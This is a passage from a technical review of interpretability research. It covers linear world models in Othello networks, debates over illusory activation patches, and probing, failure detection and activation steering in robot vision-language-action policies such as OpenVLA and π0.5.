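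A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the representation was linear after all. The earlier probes had labelled discs "black" or "white", but the network represents each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. If a square's value along this direction is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", a black disc gives 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so a linear probe for "black" finds no consistent pattern. With the new labels, linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same code even in a one-layer version of the network.

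Nanda and colleagues could now edit the represented board by simple steering. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square at every layer reduced the average error from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the gradient method did. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc and reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

Their account of the network was still incomplete. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete correct board. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so the network may use a shortcut that does not require the whole board. Yet edits to the board representation still changed the moves correctly in late positions, with an average error of 0.11. A successful edit shows that the output can follow the board representation, but the network may also have other ways to find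 a move.

### When a pattern counts as a representation

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a working criterion that many researchers accept. A pattern of activity counts as a representation if researchers can reliably decode the expected information from it, and if changing the pattern changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. This lets experiments test whether the information is something "the rest of the network can use".

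The Othello board meets both conditions. Phrase boundaries in BERT's final layer meet only the first when the word is visible. The expected change has to be specific, since almost any large disturbance changes behaviour. In Othello, the prediction was a particular set of legal moves, which a random disturbance would be very unlikely to produce. For most properties of language, researchers can't predict the effect nearly so precisely, so their predictions are more likely to come true by chance.

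### Patches that work through an unused pathway

Makelov and colleagues found that a patch can have the expected effect without revealing how the network normally works. In their example, a network copies a number x to its output through three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x). The output is the sum of these activations, weighted by 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit contributes to it, because the first has a weight of zero and the second, which could affect the output, always has an activation of zero.

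Suppose researchers patch from a run with an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1.

| What they patch | Hidden activations afterwards | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch changes the output to 5, just as patching the third unit does. It uses a direction that mixes the first two units. The first unit differs between the runs, and the patch transfers half of that difference to the second unit, which then affects the output. Researchers who saw only the output might conclude that the network stores x in the first two units.

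Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. The model should complete the sentence with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention modules in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, while the MLP block in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect. They then measured how far each patch reduced the model's average preference for the correct name, where 100% means the preference disappears and anything higher means it reverses.

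| Patch | MLP block, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP block, the "disconnected part" is the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output. If the direction is the one the network uses, removing this part should make no difference, but doing so eliminated most of the effect. In the residual stream, the researchers removed the part that the relevant later attention modules cannot read, and the effect barely changed. The search could find an effective direction in the MLP block even after they replaced the block's weights with random ones. They recommend searching in the residual stream and checking which components write to the direction and which read from it.

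Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend the search method their group had developed. They count the MLP direction as a failure to find anything because it changed only 4.2% of the answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect matters because several components often contribute to the same signal. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction using a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

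Their more basic objection is that the test for a disconnected part can reject a good direction. In the three-unit network, the third unit's direction itself has a disconnected part. When Wu and colleagues remove that part and leave the direction at its reduced length, the patch changes the output only to 1.8 instead of 5. Rescaling the direction to length 1 brings the output back to 5, but the same treatment also gives 5 for the misleading direction, because removing the disconnected part leaves both pointing along (0, 2, 1). The test therefore cannot separate good from bad directions in this network with either scaling.

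The two groups agree on much of the evidence. Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 and changed 70% of the answers by patching the residual stream, but only 4% by patching the MLP block. The groups disagree about whether a pathway that becomes active only under patching is an "illusion" or simply a fact about the network. Makelov and colleagues' worry seems justified if the goal is to explain the network's ordinary behaviour, because the second unit in their example is inactive on every input.

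Unusual activations are a problem for other interventions too. In the light-sensor network, L and R are never both positive, so the ablated vector (1.5, 1.5) is one that no input can produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention often push activations outside their natural range, where they can activate circuits that are normally silent. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, checks for this by measuring how far a patched activation a lies from the average μ:

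D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

The matrix Σ describes how the activations normally vary, so a given distance raises D more in a direction where they vary little. By default, the library flags a patch if D is above 2, and treats it as harmful if it also has a substantial effect on the output. A fixed threshold is crude because a typical activation with 100 dimensions has a D of about 10. The edits to impossible Othello boards also suggest that not every unusual activation is misleading. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) therefore scores such detectors on interventions for which the correct verdict is known.

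### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

Searching for the right direction is a form of learning, so it raises the same worry as a powerful probe. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the search is not limited to directions. They start with a proposed algorithm, such as one that works out the order of the names and then picks the answer. A learned map converts the activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the order of the names. The researchers copy those coordinates from one run to another, convert the result back into activations, and check whether the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same change.

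If the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complicated, a perfect match provably exists between any algorithm and any network, under certain assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that each layer has, for every possible output, some activation that produces it, and that the network solves the task. The map can then identify the input from its activations, work out what the algorithm would answer, and choose activations that produce that answer. Because the map itself computes the algorithm's answer, the match gives no information about how the network computes its own.

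Sutter and colleagues found that this also happens in practice, even with networks that cannot do the task. In Pythia language models with random weights, swaps made using a sufficiently complex nonlinear map gave the expected answer 100% of the time. Linear maps came close to 100% only on a fully trained model.

The proof does not guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data, or that the map will work on new inputs. One algorithm for a simpler task stayed at about 50% even with a nonlinear map, probably because the map was too small. The complexity of the map is also informative. Simpler maps were enough later in training, much as a probe's description length is shorter when the information is in a convenient form.

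Most researchers therefore restrict themselves to linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case in which a pretrained large language model uses a nonlinear representation of a causal variable, although small recurrent networks do. This is reassuring, but researchers have mostly searched with linear methods, which would miss such a case. In Othello, the linear result is stronger evidence than the nonlinear one that the network uses a representation of the board. An intervention that adds one fixed direction is much less able to compute the answer itself than one that uses gradient descent through a nonlinear probe.

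## Reading object states, actions and coming failures from robot policies

It is easy to list what an Othello player needs to know, namely the colour of each disc and whose turn it is. For a robot at a kitchen table, researchers have to choose which facts to look for and then find out whether each one is true in every camera frame. A simulator makes checking the facts much easier because it stores the position of every object. Most of the work so far therefore uses simulated tasks, often from the LIBERO benchmark. Much of it also studies the same policy (the program that chooses a robot's actions). That policy is OpenVLA, an open VLA model with 7 billion parameters, built on the language model Llama 2.

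### Passing symbols to a cognitive architecture

A cognitive architecture is a program that reasons with explicit symbols and rules. One of them, DIARC, can infer that a bowl cannot be on a plate and inside a drawer at the same time, but it cannot use a vector of 4,096 activations. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025), Lu, Li and colleagues at Tufts University used probes to translate OpenVLA's activations into DIARC's symbols.

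OpenVLA attempted ten LIBERO tasks until it had completed each one five times. Each task was to pick up a black bowl from a described location and put it on a plate. Code that read the simulator's state labelled each frame with 224 facts about objects, such as on(bowl, plate), and 12 about actions, such as grasped(bowl) and should-move-towards(plate). At the start of an episode, should-move-towards(bowl) is true. When the gripper closes on the bowl, grasped(bowl) becomes true and the target changes to the plate. At the end, on(bowl, plate) becomes true.

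Llama 2 has 32 layers, which gives 33 places to probe if the input to the first layer is counted as layer 0. Lu and colleagues trained two linear probes at each place, one for objects and one for actions, for a total of 66. Each probe uses the usual formula, y = sigmoid(Wh + b), but y holds a separate probability for every fact. They split the data into training and test sets by episode.

For most layers, the average accuracy for each type of fact was above 0.90. Only layer 0 stood out, with much lower accuracy for every type. The results did not show the order Lu and colleagues had expected, with facts about objects easiest to decode in early layers and facts about actions easiest in later ones, where the network has combined the image with the instruction.

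They attribute this to how little the labels varied. Apart from the two black bowls, every object started in the same place in all ten tasks, and the robot always picked up one of those bowls and put it on the plate. This made the labels easy to decode at almost any layer, which could hide a real difference between layers.

The label filtering makes the accuracies even harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues removed facts that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the training frames. This excluded facts that never changed, such as whether the stove was on, but a fact true in 98% of frames would remain. Suppose one type of fact has three instances, true in 98%, 5% and 10% of frames. Always guessing the more common value for each instance would score 98%, 95% and 90%, an average of 94%, so a probe with 90% accuracy would do worse than guessing. Lu and colleagues did not balance the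 classes, and they report neither a majority baseline nor selectivity.

The weak result at layer 0 is the best sign that the later layers contain useful information. Every probe can learn the most common answer through the constant b, so a well-trained probe on useless activations should score about as well as always guessing that answer. The later layers did much better than layer 0, so they probably beat this constant guess too. This argument is only indirect, because a probe can also score badly if its training goes wrong.

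All 50 episodes were successes, so the probes may be unreliable as monitors for failed grasps. In a successful episode, the gripper closes at a predictable stage of the movement and then holds the bowl. A probe could learn to detect that stage instead of the grasp, and might then still output grasped(bowl) when the gripper closes on empty air.

The link to DIARC runs in real time. At every time step, one probe reads the layer that works best for objects, another reads the layer that works best for actions, and DIARC adds the predicted facts to its store of beliefs. A screen shows the camera image next to the facts as they change, and the user can go back through a finished episode. So far DIARC only monitors the robot, and using its reasoning to stop or correct the robot remains future work.

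### Decoding what happens next

The camera image already shows where the bowl is, so it is not surprising that the present scene can be decoded from a policy's activations. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, tried to decode how the scene was about to change. They averaged OpenVLA's input vectors for all the patches of an image, which gave one embedding e for each time step t, and trained probes to predict the change over the next K steps from the activations at time t:

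Δe = e_{t+K} − e_t

The study used 400 episodes from four groups of LIBERO tasks. Depending on the task group, the best probes had an R² of 0.09 to 0.18 when predicting one step ahead and 0.52 to 0.67 when predicting 30 steps ahead. The longer prediction is easier because most of the change from one frame to the next is noise, while most of the change over 30 steps comes from the robot's movement.

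As a baseline, Molinari and colleagues trained the same kinds of probe on the current embedding. These did worse than the probes on OpenVLA's activations in every case, so OpenVLA's layers had made information about the coming change easier to decode. Probes on the middle layers worked best. Linear probes did at least as well as MLPs, though 400 episodes may be too few to train an MLP properly. In an early checkpoint of OpenVLA, the activations did not always beat the baseline, which suggests that further training helped.

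Molinari and colleagues interpret their findings as a world model, meaning knowledge of how the environment changes from one state to the next. A simpler explanation is that the activations encode progress through a familiar task. Each recorded scene has only one continuation, and the tasks are repetitive, so what comes next depends on how the task usually goes as much as on physics. If the activations encoded only "halfway through reaching for the mug", a probe could still predict the next 30 steps fairly well. Some policies do seem largely to replay fixed movements. Distinguishing between these explanations requires keeping the scene the same and varying the action.

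Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this in a simulator. An ordinary probe has one fixed direction for a quantity such as the height of a mug. But the mug's future height depends on what the robot does, so their probe uses a direction that depends on the candidate actions u:

ψ(F_u(x)) = λ(x) · γ_ψ(u)

Here x is the current physical state, F_u(x) is the state after the actions, and ψ is the quantity of interest. The activation vector is λ(x), and γ_ψ(u) is the direction for that quantity and those actions. The future value of the quantity is the projection of the present activations onto this direction.

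Suppose the activations are just two numbers, the mug's height in centimetres and a 1 if the gripper is holding it. For the action "raise the arm by 5 cm", the direction could be (1, 5). If the mug is at 10 cm and in the gripper, the activations are (10, 1) and the prediction is 15 cm. If the gripper is empty, they are (10, 0) and the prediction stays at 10 cm. A probe that added a fixed amount for each action would get one of these cases wrong.

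Jeong and colleagues calculate the direction for a real action sequence from a list of numbers called the sequence's signature. The first-level terms are the totals of each control signal over the sequence. The second-level terms combine pairs of signals and depend on their order, so turning and then moving forward gives different values from moving forward and then turning. The direction is a learned linear function of these terms.

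They tested the probe on OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs eight actions at a time, in one task with a white mug, a yellow-and-white mug and two plates. At 404 points in the rollouts, they restored the simulator and tried the policy's own short action sequence and 31 variations on it. The table gives the R² for predicting how far each mug moved, in episodes not used for training.

| Change in position | Activations only | Actions have the same effect in every state | Effect of actions depends on the state | Unrestricted MLP |
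| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White mug, x | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| White mug, y | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| White mug, height | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, x | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, y | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, height | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The activations alone predict much of the movement, because they determine the policy's own actions and the other 31 sequences are variations on those actions. Letting an action's effect depend on the state improves every prediction, and an unrestricted MLP adds little more. For the white mug's height after the actions, rather than its change in height, a probe of the current height had an R² of 0.64, compared with 0.95 for the full probe.

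Jeong and colleagues' conclusion that the representation encodes "what an action will do to the objects" seems too strong. In the example with two numbers, the activations contain only the height and whether the gripper is holding the mug. The rule that raising the arm lifts a held mug is in the direction (1, 5), which the probe learned from the simulator. The results show that OpenVLA-OFT's activations hold the relevant facts about the present in a form that lets a simple probe predict the effects of the 31 varied sequences. They do not show that OpenVLA-OFT itself predicts those effects, because it never received the sequences as input.

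A direction that works for decoding may also be the wrong one for control. Jeong and colleagues tried to bring the white mug closer to its plate by pushing the activations along the ordinary probe's direction. Changing from a strong backward push to a strong forward push typically moved the mug 11.3 mm the wrong way. They then combined the action-dependent probe with the slopes of the policy's action head, the small network that turns the last activations into movements. The resulting direction moved the mug 11.9 mm the right way, almost as far as the 12.3 mm achieved with slopes measured in the simulator.

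### Detecting failure on unfamiliar tasks

For engineers, whether an attempt will fail is often a more immediate question than where the mug will be. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to predict failure from the last layer of a VLA model. They wanted it to work on tasks that were not in its training data, since a general-purpose robot will often encounter new ones.

The only labels are whether each rollout succeeded or failed in the end. In one version of the detector, a small MLP g reads the activation vector e at each time step, and its outputs add up to a failure score:

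s_t = sigmoid(g(e₁)) + sigmoid(g(e₂)) + … + sigmoid(g(e_t))

If the first three outputs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the score after three steps is 1.2. Training pushes the score towards t in failed rollouts and towards zero in successful ones. A second version uses an LSTM, a network that carries memory from step to step.

The alarm threshold comes from conformal prediction, which limits the rate of false alarms. The simplest version takes the highest score from each of 19 successful rollouts and sets the threshold at the 18th lowest. If a new success is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it exceeds the threshold at most 10% of the time. SAFE uses a version in which the threshold changes during the rollout. The guarantee depends on new rollouts resembling the old ones, which is doubtful on an unfamiliar task.

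In LIBERO, the simulator stops as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed rollouts run until the time limit. Gu and colleagues noticed that a detector could therefore separate successes from failures perfectly by the end just by counting time steps. To prevent this, they scored all the rollouts of a task at the length of its shortest one.

They compared SAFE with simpler methods that measure how close the activations are to those from past successes and failures, and with methods that use only the robot's actions, for instance by sampling ten possible actions and measuring how much they differ. The table gives the AUROC of the best method of each kind on tasks held out from training. The policies include π0 and π0-FAST from the company Physical Intelligence. SimplerEnv is a second simulated benchmark.

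| Policy and benchmark | SAFE | Other methods using activations | Methods using only actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| π0 (reproduction), SimplerEnv | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

SAFE was clearly better in two of the four cases and about equal in the others. It also adds less than a millisecond per step, whereas sampling ten actions slows the policy down considerably. On a real robot arm with 13 tasks, no method scored above 0.64 on the held-out tasks.

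When Gu and colleagues plotted π0-FAST's activations in two dimensions, failed rollouts from different tasks gathered in one region, which they call the "failure zone". In these rollouts, the arm most commonly failed by moving into odd positions and out of the camera's view. OpenVLA's failures often involved freezing or shaking. A detector could therefore be recognising a failure already in progress. In the examples from the real robot, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper. Gu and colleagues also compared the alarms with when a person judged that a rollout had gone wrong, and think some alarms may have come before that judgement.

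### Warnings before the point of no return

An alarm can come well before the end of a rollout and still be too late to help. At the University of Utah, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, measured how often a warning arrived while the robot could still succeed. They ran OpenVLA 50 times on each of ten LIBERO tasks, and 51.6% of the 500 rollouts succeeded. For failures in the test set, they went back to saved simulator states and let OpenVLA continue from each one four times, with some randomness in its actions:

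R = number of continuations that succeed / 4

The point of no return is the first tested state after which R never rises above 0.1. With four continuations, this means none succeeds.

A separate logistic regression for each time step predicted the outcome from either raw activations or sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, averaged over the previous 40 steps. Over all test frames, the AUROC was 0.80 for the raw activations and 0.81 for the SAE features. Before the point of no return, it was only 0.65 (95% CI 0.57 to 0.74) and 0.71 (95% CI 0.62 to 0.79), respectively. These intervals overlap so much that the SAE's advantage may be due to chance.

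Elapsed time probably accounts for some of the higher overall score. Late frames come almost entirely from failures, so a detector with a separate regression for each step can raise its estimate just because the rollout is still going. The AUROC was 0.68 in the first 80 steps and 0.75 in steps 240 to 319, both lower than the overall figure. Rogers and colleagues matched failures with successes at the same time step for the comparison before the point of no return.

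The choice of alarm threshold involves a hard trade-off:

| Threshold on failure probability | Successful rollouts with a false alarm | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median warning, in steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

About half of these rollouts failed. If a better policy failed in 10 of 100 attempts, the same rates at the middle threshold would give about 23 false alarms and only five or six useful warnings.

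The point of no return is a rough estimate. Each continuation has only the time left in the original rollout, so late ones can fail by running out of time. Rogers and colleagues therefore left out points of no return after step 420 of 520. Randomness in the actions can also shift the estimate. In one rollout, the arm was stuck against the roof of a microwave from about step 207, but some of the random continuations shook it free, which moved the measured point later. R also measures only whether OpenVLA can recover, and a person or a better controller might still rescue the attempt.

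The activations are averaged over the image patches at layer 0, the start of the language model, where Lu and colleagues' probes did worst. At that depth, they mostly describe the camera image, because the later layers that determine the action have not yet run. The result therefore shows that the camera image helps to predict failure, but not that OpenVLA represents its own chances of success, which is the question in the paper's title. A detector trained directly on the images might do just as well, but Rogers and colleagues did not test one.

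The picture also makes it easy to tell which task the robot is doing, and the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. OpenVLA succeeded in 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove and 80% of attempts to put a book in a caddy. Scoring each of the 500 rollouts only by its task's failure rate would give an AUROC of about 0.70. The SAE features achieved almost the same AUROC, 0.71, before the point of no return, though the two figures cover different sets of rollouts. Much of the early warning may therefore come from recognising a hard task. The test set could not rule this out because it contained new attempts at the same ten tasks.

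Some SAE features seem to respond to events within an attempt. Of the 30 rollouts in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed, and they came from four tasks. In the moka pot tasks, the feature is active when the gripper stays almost still beside a pot without lifting it. Rogers and colleagues treat such features as markers of failure rather than causes.

### Comparing activations with the actions alone

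If the visible signs of trouble are stalling and shaking, a detector might do without activations. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, built one that reads the actions instead. Many policies plan a chunk of several actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive chunks overlap. ActProbe calculates two numbers from them:

consistency error = average of (old planned action − new planned action)² over the overlap

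magnitude = length of the current chunk as a vector

If the old plan was to move 2 cm and then 3 cm, and the new plan for the same two steps is 2 cm and then −1 cm, the consistency error is (0 + 16)/2 = 8. A large value means the policy keeps changing its plan. OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so its error compares each action with the previous one. A small network with about 24,000 parameters takes the two numbers, the elapsed time and a vector that encodes the task description, and outputs a probability of failure.

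Huang and colleagues trained ActProbe and SAFE on the same 50 episodes per task and compared their AUROC over the first quarter of each rollout. The table uses the MLP version of SAFE. GR00T is a policy from Nvidia, π0.5 is a successor to π0, and RoboCasa is a simulated household benchmark.

| Policy and benchmark | SAFE, familiar tasks | ActProbe, familiar tasks | SAFE, new tasks | ActProbe, new tasks |
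| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Each detector won twice on familiar tasks, but ActProbe won every time on new tasks, by an average of 0.09. According to Huang and colleagues, this is because the activations mix the appearance of the scene with the policy's behaviour, so a probe learns the scenes it was trained on.

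Information other than activations and actions also affects the comparison. The task description helps ActProbe a good deal. When Huang and colleagues removed it in tests with GR00T, ActProbe clearly beat SAFE in two of five task categories, clearly lost in two and was level in one. Elapsed time may also help. If successful rollouts end early, the first quarter of a successful rollout is shorter than the first quarter of a failed one, and a detector that tracks time can use that difference.

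Both detectors did poorly on a real humanoid robot. Huang and colleagues tested versions trained only in simulation and counted a detector as correct if it raised an alarm in a failed attempt or raised none in a successful one. ActProbe was correct in 11 of 24 attempts and SAFE in 5. The better of two trivial rules, always raising an alarm or never raising one, would be correct in at least 12.

The policy computes its actions from the last layer's activations, so SAFE's weaker results on new tasks probably come from what its probe learned rather than from information missing in those activations. ActProbe's lead on familiar tasks grew with more data, up to 200 episodes per task.

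So far, access to the activations has helped with some policies but has not reliably improved early warning of failure on new tasks. Neither group reports a more direct test, which would give a detector the actions, elapsed time and task description, then measure how much adding the activations improves it.

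## Changing a robot policy's activations to learn what drives its movements

To learn which activations move a robot's arm, robotics researchers ablate, steer or patch them during a rollout and observe what the robot does. A failure detector cannot show this because it uses a policy's activations without changing them. The results of these interventions are harder to interpret than a changed word in a language model's output, because every altered action changes the next camera image and almost any large disturbance makes the task fail. The most useful experiments therefore test whether an intervention produces a particular predicted movement.

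### Neurons for "slow" and "low"

At the University of California, Berkeley, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, worked with single neurons in the MLP blocks. The output of such a block is a weighted sum:

MLP(x) = f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + f₃(x)w₃ + …

Here f₁(x) is the first neuron's activation for input x, and w₁ is a fixed vector that this neuron adds to the residual stream. Häon and colleagues multiplied each w by the model's output matrix, as in the logit lens, and looked at the highest-scoring tokens. One neuron's top ten included "slow", "slowest" and "calm". A neuron's name comes from what it adds to the output, not from what activates it, so finding the name takes no robot data. The method works because a VLA model keeps the vocabulary of the language model it was built from, even though it now outputs only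 actions.

To steer the robot, researchers picked a group of neurons with similar names and fixed their activations at a chosen value, whatever the input. They tested this in OpenVLA on ten long simulated tasks, fixing 10 or 20 neurons at values from 2 to 20. The gripper moved 28% farther on average with the "fast" neurons fixed than with the "slow" ones, though the difference ranged from almost nothing to 149% depending on the settings. Because this compares two interventions, it does not show how far either one moved the policy from its normal behaviour.

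For tests on a real UR5 arm, Häon and colleagues trained π0-FAST on 75 demonstrations of carrying a toy penguin to a basket at a low, medium or high height, and separately on 120 demonstrations of moving a toy seal to a plate at three speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed, so any link in the model between the word "low" and a low carry must have come from somewhere other than this training. They then fixed the activations of six neurons at 10 and compared ten rollouts per condition.

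Fixing the "low" neurons gave the lowest carries, and fixing the "slow" neurons gave the smallest movements. Fixing six random neurons made little difference, which is the main reason to believe these two results. Adding words such as "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than fixing the neurons. Fixing the "high" and "fast" neurons left the robot's behaviour close to normal, perhaps because it already moved high and fast.

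The speed result is also less direct than the height result. The arm carried out only the unsteered actions, and the researchers calculated what the steered policy would have done at each step, so nobody saw the arm do a whole task slowly. The neuron labels are also imprecise, since two of the six "low" neurons also had "high" among their top tokens.

### Switching off and amplifying SAE features

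Many things that matter in a robot's task, such as the moment just before a grasp, have no obvious name. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues at Purdue University (2026) therefore picked sparse autoencoder (SAE) features by what the robot was doing. They reduced each path of the gripper to a few key points, chosen so that straight lines between them stayed close to the real path. They grouped similar key points into events, such as a grasp or a release, then scored each SAE feature by how sharply its activation jumped or dropped at these events.

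They switched off the highest-scoring features one at a time. If z is the list of SAE features and z′ is the same list with one feature set to zero, the edit is:

h′ = h + decoder(z′) − decoder(z)

This changes only the chosen feature's contribution and keeps whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The experiments covered OpenVLA and both parts of π0.5, a vision-language backbone and an action expert. The action expert is a smaller transformer that reads from the backbone and turns random noise into 50 planned actions in ten steps. The table gives task success in LIBERO, averaged over the features the researchers switched off.

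| Where | No edit | Event features off | Most active features off | Random features off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, editing the event features did more damage than editing the most active ones, so the size of the edit is unlikely to explain the drop in performance. In the action expert, switching off almost any high-scoring feature stopped the robot from doing anything useful. Jin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the action expert is generally fragile, rather than as evidence that the features represent events. In both OpenVLA and the action expert, editing features chosen for one task harmed other tasks about as much.

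Amplifying a feature had a more specific effect. Multiplying one action-expert feature by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and another feature in a different task added 7.2 cm. All 50 of these attempts still succeeded. But the researchers had tried six features per task, and the one behind the 6.1 cm increase had been chosen at random rather than by its event scores.

When a real robot arm had to approach either red or yellow bags of chips, suppressing selected features in the expert's last layer left the gripper farther from the requested bags. Reliably sending the gripper to the other colour remains future work.

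In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) chose features using activation statistics and named them by watching video of the rollouts. *RoboIRS* (2026) reports that they separated features for movements that recur across tasks from features that memorise one episode, and checked some of the features by steering. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports that these features could steer which object π0.5 chose on a real arm when the instruction was empty. This is better evidence that the features drive the arm's movements than a failed task would be, because random damage to the activations would rarely send the arm to a different object.

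The number of general features researchers find may depend on their method. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) argues that there are many such features if researchers fit the SAE to every token separately and keep only the feature names that still hold in new episodes.

Fragility also varies by model. When Grant and colleagues switched off single features in the action experts of π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, in most layers at least 40% of the tests cut success by 50 percentage points or more. In OpenVLA-OFT and two smaller models, X-VLA and SmolVLA, under 10% of tests had that large an effect in almost every layer.

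### Writing one task's activations into another

An object and the place where it usually sits go together in the training data, so steering one feature can't easily tell them apart. Grant and colleagues, at Case Western Reserve University, tried a much larger edit. They recorded a policy's activations while it successfully did task A. Then they started task B, in a different scene, and at every time step overwrote its activations with the recorded ones:

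H_B(t) ← H_A(t)

They did this in layers 16 and 17 of π0.5's action expert, for all 50 planned actions. The robot might look for soup in the new scene if the activations encoded a goal such as "pick up the soup", but it would repeat task A's path if they encoded a movement.

The override rate measures which task the robot followed. It uses the cosine of the angle between two action vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular:

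Δ = cos(injected action, action in A) − cos(injected action, action in B)

Suppose the original policy moved right in A and forward in B, and the injected policy moves right. Then Δ is 1 − 0 = 1, which favours A. Grant and colleagues treat values between −0.05 and 0.05 as ties. The main override rate is the share of non-tied comparisons that favour A. A second version is the share of all comparisons, including ties, in which Δ is above zero.

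| Model | Episodes | Override rate, ties left out | Override rate, ties included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% |

Ties make up only 0.3% of steps for π0.5, so they hardly matter there, but they make up 60% for X-VLA. GR00T's figure is lower, but it comes from a smaller set of episodes and is based on the gripper's velocity instead of the action vector. Only 5.6% of the steps in that set were ties, so the change of measure probably explains most of the difference. GR00T never completed task B under injection, but whether it followed task A depends on the measure used.

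Random directions of the same length gave override rates of about 50% in π0.5, which is chance, so the recorded activations matter, not just the size of the disturbance. However, the override rate is a lenient measure. When the researchers wrote in task A's activations in shuffled order, 87% of episodes still counted as overrides, so the rate can be high even if the robot does not carry out A's movements in order. On a stricter measure, which compared whole gripper paths, 87% of 338 paths in π0.5 were closer to A's path than to B's, but in the longest tasks only 11 of 24 were.

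The group repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a UR10e arm. The two tasks were putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one.

| Condition | Stacked blocks when told to move the toy | Moved the toy when told to stack blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random direction, same length | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

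In the eight misses in the last column, the arm reached for the toy but failed to grasp it, and then went off course.

Next, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper there, usually without grasping anything. When they swapped two blocks, the arm built a neat stack with the wrong colours.

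### A replayed movement or a memory for places

Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations hold a "coordinate-bound motor program", a movement tied to fixed positions in the workspace. If the activations had held a concept of the toy, combining them with the new camera image should have led the arm to the toy's current position.

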